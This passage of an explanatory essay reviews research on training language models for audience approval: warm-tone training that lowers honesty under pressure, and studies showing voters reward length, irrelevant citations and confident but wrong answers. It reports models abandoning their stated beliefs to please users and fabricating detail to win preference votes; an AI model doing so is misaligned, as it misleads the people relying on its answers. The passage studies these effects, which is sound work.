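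Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set that matched the tests more closely, with one version warm throughout and another that varied the tone by subject. Both mostly preserved accuracy on trivia and misconceptions. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm version lowered honesty in all three models, from 50% to 27% for Llama. All three were more honest with the varied version, at 42% for Llama. The paper's title therefore understates the harm from warmth, at least when a model applies it to everything.

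Neither study measured whether people preferred talking to the warm models, so their results concern a style that developers expect users to like rather than engagement itself.

### Whether people reward false detail

Training a model to win an audience is most dangerous if people prefer false answers or can't tell them from true ones. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two anonymous chatbots with web search. They estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. Longer answers did better, with a coefficient of 0.33, as did answers with more citations, at 0.21.

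For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If these are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer with one standard deviation more irrelevant citations would win about 57% of the time, about the same rate as for supporting ones. These correlations don't show that voters were rewarding the citations themselves, because an answer with many citations may also be more thorough. Voters' bias toward longer answers was less than half as strong for simple factual questions.

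Other audiences are more careful. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, reports that its users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations, and that length influenced them less. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that people preferred fewer citations in total and marked answers down when in-text citations did not match the reference list. Readers can spot such a mismatch without opening the sources, which they would have to do to detect an irrelevant citation.

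Readers can't spot many errors from the text alone. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 real conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, and 9 of those responses contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes, which shows that a vote can reward errors but not that users prefer them.

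In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers scored 3.77 on average and incorrect ones 3.62. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random correct answer would be rated higher than a random incorrect one only about 55% of the time. The participants did care about accuracy, since their trust rose by 0.45 points when they learned that an answer was correct and fell by 1.42 when they learned that it was wrong.

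A confident tone can make the problem worse. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measures the risk by multiplying how often people rely on confidently worded answers by how often those answers are wrong. If people accepted 80% of such answers and 30% were wrong, the risk would be 24%. A developer who trains a model on votes for confident answers could increase people's reliance on them without reducing the error rate.

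El and Zou suggest that real users, unlike their simulated readers, might discourage a model from fabricating, because people can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims. The accuracy ratings suggest that this effect would be weak if people voted straight after reading. It might be much stronger if they saw a fact-check first, since a wrong answer reduced trust about three times as much as a right one increased it.
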